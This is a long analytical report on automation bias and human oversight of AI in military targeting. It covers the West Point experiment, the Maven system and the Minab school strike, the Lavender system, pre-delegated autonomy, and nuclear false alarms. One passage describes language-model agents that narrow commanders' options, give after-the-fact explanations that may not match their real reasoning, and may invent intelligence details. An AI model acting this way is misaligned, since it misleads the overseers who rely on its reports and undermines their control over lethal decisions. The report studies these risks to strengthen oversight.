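During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The automated system made the initial error, and units used to relying on its automatic settings were less likely to question what it reported.

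On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own mistaken judgement. The system's answer may have been less clear than this suggests. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members had reported it descending, so the system held the right information, but people still had to find it and read it correctly.

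Always rejecting the machine's output when in doubt is unsafe, though the Patriot accidents might seem to support that rule. On the *Vincennes*, the machine's data supported holding fire, and the crew fired because they disbelieved it. If the worst error is killing people who pose no threat, it makes more sense to make stopping a shot easier than firing one. One person's doubt could be enough to stop a shot, while firing on an aircraft that the system classifies as an airliner would require more, such as a second officer who has looked at the data separately. A crew that thinks it has only minutes before an attack may be unable to follow such a rule.

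These cases can't show which fault is more common, because navies and armies investigate shootdowns but not the times an operator notices a wrong label and fixes it. Poor software design probably also contributed to both disasters, as it did to the *John S. McCain* collision.

### The West Point experiment

Researchers need a task with a known answer and control over the advice people receive to measure these faults. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave such a task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 civilians, all 25 or younger and university-educated, who had done the same task.

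Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to answer and without being able to see all of the aircraft clearly. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

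The main result is that cadets were less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to verify the answer themselves. The predicted rate of following it was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' background in AI and attitudes to it.

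"Following" here means switching to the wrong answer. It excludes participants who were wrong from the start and whose mistake the AI then confirmed, so the 8.3% figure does not mean that the cadets corrected the other 92% or so of the AI's errors.

Kahn and colleagues think military education, which at West Point includes teaching about AI, may explain the gap between cadets and civilians, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Consistent with this explanation, cadets paid more attention than the matched civilians to how well the adviser had been tested, as a good checker should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

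The difference in behaviour may have other explanations. The civilians did the task in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became familiar with AI in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying aircraft takes no technical knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that the cadets' stronger background in AI is partly due to those three years, so some of the difference in behaviour may be too. In addition, fewer than half of the cadets invited volunteered to take part.

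The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice from a system described as extensively tested, so some of the civilians' choices that were counted as automation bias may have been sensible. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

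### Why 44% is not the rate of false overrides

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. If f, the share of correct decisions that a person wrongly overrides, were that high, the cadets would make almost any useful system less accurate. With software that was wrong 10% of the time, a cadet who corrected every error would still raise the error rate to about 40%.

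The number of trials suggests that the figure measures something else. The paper describes an analysis of cases in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so the AI gave advice in about 524 easy rounds. The analysis includes 516 trials, so it must contain nearly all of these rounds, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

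The other counts support the same conclusion. The AI's advice would have been correct in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the paper classes 229 trials as algorithm aversion. If that classification were right, cadets would have refused correct advice 89% of the time, which is hard to believe when they so rarely followed wrong advice. It is much more likely that most of them already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

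The real f depends on how often the cadets' first answers were right in those rounds. If they were right 85% of the time, the counts imply an f of roughly 4%, and a cadet's checks would reduce the errors of software that was wrong 10% of the time. If they were right 70% of the time, f would be roughly 19%, and a cadet's checks would increase that software's errors. The experiment is good evidence that cadets switched to wrong answers less often than civilians did, but it doesn't show whether their checking would improve a real system.

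It also leaves out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Participants always had an aircraft to identify.

### Knowing a little about AI

The civilians came from the larger study by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more. They scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, and measured how often participants changed their answer after receiving AI advice.

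People with the least background switched about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge are more selective about when to trust it.

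Switching less often isn't necessarily better, though, because the advice was right as often as it was wrong. It's more useful to look at what share of switches corrected a wrong answer rather than spoiling a right one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, that share was about half for those with the least background in AI and nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people decide when to listen to it, although people who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways that affect their decisions.

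Horowitz and Kahn defend testing ordinary adults by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from ordinary adults. The West Point cadets did behave differently, which casts some doubt on that second claim. Neither experiment tested serving operators who had spent months with one system and learned how it behaved.

### People and AI in other fields

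Researchers have done many more experiments on civilian tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

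People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) for tasks that required choosing among fixed options, such as "approve" or "reject".

Vaccaro and colleagues also separated the experiments by whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how militaries use decision-support software.

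They illustrate the difference with experiments by one team of researchers, who used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

- On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time. With the AI they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone.
- On classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time. With the AI they reached 90%, which was better than either alone.

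In the bird task, people cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. In the hotel task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

If that is right, human checks will add less accuracy as AI becomes better than people at more tasks. But a person who is less accurate on average can still help if she has information the AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Showing the radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information did.

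The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they knew themselves. If a doctor and an AI study the same scan, the same shadow may mislead both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An analyst who looks at the same satellite image as the detector has the same problem, though less so if she also has an intercepted phone call or a report from someone on the ground.

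The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, so its results might not hold for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, checked this in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), which gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed a comparison with AI working alone.

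AI agents searched for these papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain mistakes. The experiments also varied so much that the average can't predict how any particular system would perform. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies now show the same pattern. It would be unwise to assume that having a person check an accurate AI's decisions makes them more accurate, unless someone has tested that person with that AI.

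### Training and interfaces

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that training, design and organisational processes can reduce automation bias. It draws on case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence. Case studies can suggest remedies, but experiments are needed to show how well the remedies work, and the experimental evidence is fairly limited.

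A common proposal is to have the software explain its recommendations or show how confident it is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is because participants had little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right, so participants could not find out which of the AI's explanations to believe.

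Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback of this kind. People who had explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), but plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies compared people who got feedback with otherwise similar people who didn't, and Berger and colleagues say such experiments are needed before anyone can conclude that feedback caused the improvement. In three studies with detailed data, they did find that participants gradually learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from.

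Telling people where a system fails may help more than a general explanation. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses to people improved their joint performance with it in a control task. Analysts warned that a target detector does badly in snow, for example, could check its labels more closely in winter and leave more of them alone in summer. Unlike general advice to be careful, such a warning could raise c without raising f much.

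Another approach is to give people and software different parts of the job. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and their average gain was not statistically significant. In the 2026 follow-up, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, including when measured against the better of the two working alone. They warn that this finding is exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it fits what happened with the radiologists. Software could search every image while the analyst finds out who is in the building, instead of both judging the same picture.

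Interfaces can also make people think before they see the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that concluded that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. One way to do this is to hide the software's label until the analyst has recorded her own, though this takes extra time. The West Point experiment can't show how much this helps, because every participant gave a first answer before seeing any advice.

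Experience alone does not reliably prevent automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendations, but also a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

Feedback may be the most promising of these changes, but it is hard to provide in war. After a strike, analysts can sometimes learn whether a building was a barracks, so an analyst gets some feedback on the errors she let through. But if she rejects a target, nobody strikes it, and she may never learn whether she was right. She therefore gets very little feedback on her false overrides, and her commanders can't work out f from combat records.

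Trainers could fill that gap with exercises that mix wrong recommendations in with correct ones. They could count how many of each the analyst rejected, and show her the answers afterwards. For very accurate software, the exercises would need to include many recommendations. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, whether her checking makes the results more accurate can depend on whether she wrongly rejects 0.5% or 1% of correct recommendations, and trainers would need about 2,000 correct recommendations to tell those two rates apart.

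## How speed and volume change human judgement in targeting

An analyst who catches half of the software's errors in an exercise may catch far fewer in a war, when she has less time for each recommendation. That time depends on the number of recommendations, how quickly they arrive and how many people share the work.

### The reviewing load

Suppose software sends a headquarters 1,000 recommendations a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, enough work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If each review took 20 seconds, one person could finish them all in less than six hours. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

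| Time per recommendation | Hours of work for 1,000 | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 72 seconds | 20 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 125 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 500 |

How long a review should take depends on what the reviewer has to find out. In 20 seconds she can read the label and see whether the marker on the map sits on a building. In ten minutes she can compare a recent image with an old one and check civilian maps of the same place. Finding out who uses the building may take hours, particularly if she has to ask another agency.

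Reviewers have less time for each recommendation when recommendations arrive in bursts, even if the daily total is the same. If 1,000 recommendations arrive evenly over 24 hours, seven reviewers on duty at any moment can give each one ten minutes. If they all arrive within two hours, the same seven people have about 50 seconds for each. The headquarters would need 84 reviewers on duty to keep to ten minutes.

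The reported figures from Iran are on this scale. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At ten minutes each, eight people could review 340 targets a day. The real workload was surely larger, because staff also review targets they reject and several people look at each one. Even so, the United States can afford a few dozen or a few hundred more analysts. If its reviewers had only seconds per target, it would be because somebody decided to strike very many targets at once or to assign very few people to check them.

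### Maven in the war against Iran

The 18th Airborne Corps claims that about 20 people with the Maven Smart System can match a cell of more than 2,000. This fits the arithmetic surprisingly well, since 20 people each working an eight-hour shift could spend just under ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day if they did nothing else. But the claim comes from exercises, and staff size doesn't show how many wrong targets the staff would approve.

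Maven saves some time without reducing human judgement. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. Copying coordinates between programs requires no deliberation, and a tired person may copy them wrongly.

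Other functions bear more directly on the decision to strike. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ranks Maven's targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

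Officials say that people still decide, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions." That may be true, but it doesn't show how much the person deciding knew. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

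The clearest evidence that Maven shortened the thinking as well as the clerical work comes from people familiar with a Pentagon investigation into the Minab school strike. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list, which included assessing whether each target served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

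### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that two missiles hit the school, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, says three struck the compound.

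The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating them appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, satellite images showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and markings for children's games. The school also had a website.

American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

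CNN found that the targeting system had also flagged some Iranian records as old and in need of review. Three people familiar with the process said senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). Much of the intelligence was more than ten years old. Analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

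US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one and later refilled a few posts. Apparently, nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. It is also unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

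AI's role is harder to establish. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials blamed people rather than AI. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI, faulty intelligence and old imagery among the causes. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent records, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

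These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. If staff assumed that Maven would warn them about old records and it did not, the software worked as designed and the staff misunderstood what it did. This would be an error of omission, a kind of error the West Point experiment could not measure.

Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are in some tension, since one describes staff who were waiting for a warning and the other describes commanders who had one and went ahead. Both may be right about different people. Alerts may also have been on so many Iranian records that they no longer helped anyone decide which targets to check. The published reports don't establish whether either explanation is correct.

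They also do not establish that an AI system put the school on the list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point. The site had been in the database for years, and planners could have picked it without AI. This matters because some coverage infers "AI chose the school" from "Maven helped produce the target list".

The Pentagon has released very little. The investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April. A US official told CNN that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further investigation. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous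 officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming the software, the database or their superiors. A UN-backed fact-finding mission did publish its conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

A slower process could well have saved the school if it had included ten minutes to check a recent satellite image or search for the school's name. More time with the same database entry would not have helped, because the entry was wrong and everything Maven displayed about the site may have been based on it.

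Software can do some of this work. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps. Such a check takes seconds per target, and fatigue would not affect it, even after a thousand targets. Nobody had set the software to run checks before the Minab strike, so the strike would be an odd reason for militaries to use less software for checking.

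### Lavender and the choice of a threshold

Israel's Lavender system identifies people rather than buildings. The best-known account is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

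The Israeli military denied this description. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers are right, the 20-second check was almost useless. They said the army knew from a sample of several hundred names that about 10% were wrong, which would be 3,700 of 37,000 people. Checking that the target was a man would rule out women marked by mistake, but most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men too, such as police officers or someone who had been given a militant's old phone.

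The officers also described an earlier decision that may have mattered more than the 20 seconds that drew most of the attention. Commanders had to decide how high a score made someone a target. One officer said the number of targets changed all the time because it depended on where commanders set the threshold for a Hamas operative. When they defined the term broadly, the system began to flag civil defence workers and police. According to the investigation, commanders also decided that killing up to 15 or 20 civilians was acceptable for each junior militant.

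If commanders lower the required score and this adds 10,000 names, of which 30% are wrong, they put 3,000 more people who are not militants on the list. An analyst who gets 20 seconds per name will correct few of those errors, however conscientious she is. On this account, human judgement shaped who was bombed mainly through a commander's choice of the required score, made before the analyst saw any name.

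The two accounts are compatible, since a low threshold does more damage when the later check is weak, but they suggest different remedies. Giving each analyst more time helps if she can find out something new about the person. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 100 analysts about 46 eight-hour days, which is slow but possible in a long war. Raising the threshold works at once and needs no extra staff, but it also removes some real militants from the list.

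### When there is no time to approve

A defending force may not be able to choose a slower process. If a missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres per second comes over a ship's horizon 27 kilometres away, it will arrive in 90 seconds. The ship's interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile. A missile three times as fast would arrive in 30 seconds.

Drone swarms also increase the number of decisions an officer must make. If 60 drones reach a ship within two minutes and she takes ten seconds to approve each shot, she can approve 12. A better interface might double that, which would still leave 36 drones. In cyber defence, hostile code can copy itself to the next machine before an analyst has opened the first alert. These examples are simplified, but they show why requiring approval for every action would sometimes mean losing the ship or the network.

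The usual reply is that people can make the decision earlier. A captain can decide in advance what the system may engage, in which area, for how long and at what level of confidence. She might let it fire for the next six hours at anything that approaches from the north faster than an airliner can fly, and require an officer's approval for anything slower. Each of these settings does a different job:

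- The type of target excludes things the captain does not want to hit.
- The area keeps the system away from places with civilian traffic.
- The time limit forces someone to look at the situation again before renewing the permission.
- The threshold sets how much evidence the system needs, and so how it trades missed missiles against mistaken shots.

An officer can also approve firing at a whole swarm instead of at each drone. In cyber defence, commanders can let software disconnect an infected machine without approval, since they can reconnect it later, but require approval for anything that damages someone else's network. Even automatic disconnection needs exceptions, such as for machines that run a hospital.

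This reply is convincing when the categories are reliable, but they may not be. For example, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. A rule to fire only at missiles does not protect a pilot whose aircraft the system has classified as a missile.

Quick approval is also only one part of defence. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The Army's investigation describes the wider Iranian attack during those hours as the most intense sustained aerial attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. US and allied forces intercepted most of it, but they did not detect this drone, so removing the human approval step would not have saved anyone there.

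The argument from lack of time is strongest when the enemy controls the timing, but in an attack on fixed sites, the attacker chooses when to strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time available to finalise targets in Iran. Such an order can have good military reasons, since mobile launchers scatter after the first explosions and an enemy will use any air defences it still has. These are reasons to hit launchers and air defences on the first day, but much weaker reasons to hit a fixed building whose record nobody has checked for years, because the building will still be there after analysts check it. If analysts have time to verify only some of the targets, a commander can strike those and leave the rest for later.

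### What people lose by deciding earlier

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, defends early decisions as more than a necessity. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an AI's errors in combat, and that the most important judgements belong in the system's design.

Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. The van may carry explosives or a family. The soldiers look for clues, such as how it moves, when it appears and whether it is near a known threat. Santoro argues that if such clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for deciding to kill someone.

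According to Santoro, the objection that combat is too unusual for any model to have learned it also applies to people. If a system trained on a large amount of data can't interpret a situation, there is little reason to expect one exhausted soldier to do so.

Any rule for white vans will miss some attackers or hit some families, and reducing one error increases the other. Santoro says that political leaders and commanders should choose the balance beforehand, because individual soldiers will choose differently depending on how tired or frightened they are. He is right that the choice should not depend on who is on shift. Deciding beforehand also leaves a record, so people can ask a minister why she accepted a given risk to civilians.

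Santoro would still have operators watch for signs that the system as a whole is failing, such as strange outputs or a change in what it attacks, and step in when they see them. He does not want them to second-guess its individual decisions.

His conclusion depends heavily on a condition he states himself, that the operator has no more information than the system. That is usually true in the seconds before a missile hits, but it was not true of Minab, where the information was on the internet and in another American database. Someone who can make a phone call, or who remembers driving past the building, has a reason other than intuition to overrule the system.

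Minab is also a difficult case for the monitoring role. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets, or less than 0.1% of the strikes, so an operator watching for unusual patterns would have seen nothing strange. She might, however, have noticed how many approved targets had old records. Monitoring can reveal a careless process, but someone still has to look at the individual buildings.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University are more worried about moving judgement earlier. Their *Losing the Loop* (2026) describes how, as systems become more autonomous, human authority moves from the moment of action to design, programming and authorisation. The people who act no longer deliberate, and responsibility spreads across designers, commanders and operators until it is hard to say who decided to attack.

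They particularly emphasise friction, meaning the delays and handovers that once made people stop and think. A delay also gives new information time to arrive. For example, a rule written on Monday can't reflect that a family moved into a building on Wednesday, and if the system acts immediately on Thursday, nobody has a chance to learn that the family is there.

They also worry that commanders may judge the results with the same data that produced the decision. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks and an image shows the building destroyed, the system records a destroyed barracks. The strike looks like a success, and the error stays in the database to support the next decision. To catch the error, someone has to find out from a source outside the system what the building was.

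Annett and Giordano propose outputs that people can understand, logs that investigators can audit, and compulsory human checkpoints when an operation crosses a defined threshold of escalation. They would allow more autonomy when time is short and require deeper human involvement when the risk is high. This leaves open the hardest cases, in which a decision is both urgent and very risky. They also say that greater autonomy measurably affects how operators think, but they give no measurements, so their account is more useful for suggesting effects to test than as evidence of how often those effects occur.

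The proposal for logs deserves more attention than it usually gets, because without a record of what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw and how long she looked, nobody can tell whether the review did any good. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Hehir (2026) in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Santoro's proposal also depends on such records. He says that responsibility should extend to engineers and procurement officers, with different consequences for honest mistakes and for negligence, and investigators can hardly tell those apart if they can't reconstruct what happened.

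Santoro and the two National Defense University authors all want people involved both in design and during operations, so they disagree less than it first appears. They differ on whether a person should be able to stop an individual attack. The answer probably depends on whether that person could learn something in the time available that the designers could not have known. This is much more likely when the target is a school or a named person than when it is an incoming missile.

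### How software agents shape the options

When software writes the options, it also narrows commanders' choices before they approve anything. *The US Department of Defense is using ML algorithms* (Maruccia) reports that in 2024 CENTCOM tried an AI engine that recommended attack plans and weapons, and found that it did not match human standards. Language models have improved a great deal since, and the Pentagon now wants agents built on them to produce new options within seconds.

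Suppose a commander asks for ways to stop missile launches from a coastal province. One agent might search the databases and find 400 sites connected with missiles. A second scores them by importance and keeps 40. A third matches those to available aircraft and weapons and removes any that can't be reached in time. A fourth groups the rest into three plans, and a fifth writes a summary of each, with a legal justification.

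The commander then has a real choice among three plans, but the agents have already made many smaller choices. They have interpreted "stop" as "destroy", although jamming the launchers' communications might have worked. They have decided what makes a site important. They have probably left out the option of waiting, since nobody asked for it. If one plan comes first and has the most confident summary, she may well read the others as inferior versions of it. Annett and Giordano call this a framing effect that begins before deliberation.

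Human staffs, too, have always handed generals a short list, sometimes with one plan they want and two that nobody would pick. A commander can question her staff, though, and she may know that one planner always favours air strikes. With AI agents, the reasons for dropping a site from the list may be scattered over thousands of intermediate steps, and the explanation a language model gives afterwards may not describe the actual cause. If every headquarters uses the same model, they may all overlook the same option.

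A lawyer who reads a well-drafted justification for a strike may also take it as confirmation that someone has examined the target. But if the agent that wrote it used the same database as the agent that chose the target, the justification will support the choice even when the database is wrong. A justification for striking the Minab site could have been legally sound for a naval building. Language models may also invent details, and Hehir warns that someone could approve, within seconds, a recommendation based on a partly invented intelligence assessment.

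Several changes could widen the choice again. The software could show which options it dropped and why, give the age and origin of each fact, and always include waiting as an option. A separate agent with access to different sources could argue against each plan. Before she sees the list, the commander could write down what she would do, much as an analyst can label an image before seeing the software's label. Each of these takes some of the time that the agents save, but a commander who has saved several hours of planning can usually spare a few minutes to ask what is missing.

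## Crisis and nuclear decisions

A leader who has to decide whether a nuclear attack is under way has almost no past cases to learn from, whereas a commander picking targets for air strikes can often wait a day and has staff who can learn from thousands of earlier strikes. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, or ever used one against a country that could retaliate with its own. Developers therefore have no collection of right and wrong decisions to retaliate that they could use to train an AI system, as they might use a million labelled pictures to train an image detector.

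Unlike a building that an analyst has to identify as a school or a barracks, a rival government tries to guess what the leader will do and may strike first if it expects an attack. A leader who wrongly expects an attack can therefore provoke one. Rivals would also react to automation itself. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people then have less control. A government might automate to gain that credibility, but it would lose a chance to stop a mistake.

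A mistaken launch against a nuclear power could bring retaliation in about half an hour. An air strike on the wrong house is just as irreversible for the people it kills, but the command can correct its records before the next strike.

### The false alarm of September 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for Oko, a satellite network that watched American missile fields for launches. The system reported one intercontinental missile and then four more. The duty officer was Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and engineer. Tensions were high. The Soviet military had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner, three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

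Petrov's job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, and he could not launch anything himself. He decided the alarm was false, reported a malfunction and waited for evidence of an attack, which never came. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

Petrov later spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also gave two reasons for his decision, according to PBH Network's *Meet The Man Who Singlehandedly Prevented Nuclear Armageddon*. Nobody starts a war with only five missiles, he said, and he distrusted the system because its makers had rushed it. The article's title overstates his role, since his superiors might also have dismissed the alarm. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, is more cautious in the text of *The Man Who Saved the World*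 than in the title, saying that his decision "may have" saved the world from nuclear war. Petrov himself was certain that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack.

Petrov's one correct dismissal is weak evidence of good judgement. An officer who ignored every alarm would also have been right that night, but would have dismissed a real attack too. Petrov's reasons are better evidence than the outcome, because they could have helped him tell a false alarm from a real attack.

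### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. An alarm from such a system may seem to make an attack almost certain. In fact it depends on how likely an attack was before the siren went off, which statisticians call the prior. Let p be the prior for a given hour, d the chance that the system detects an attack, and a the chance of a false alarm in an hour without one. Bayes' rule then gives

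chance of an attack, given an alarm = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + a × (1 − p))

If the chance of an attack in a given hour is one in a million, 100 million hours will contain about 100 attacks. The system will detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. If the chance is one in a thousand, the same number of hours will contain 100,000 attacks, and the system will give 99,000 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. About 91% of alarms will then be real, with the same equipment.

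| Chance of an attack in a given hour | Chance that an alarm is real, with one false alarm per 10,000 hours | The same, with one false alarm per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (one attack in about 114 years) | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (one in about 14 months) | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (one in about six weeks) | 91% | 9% |

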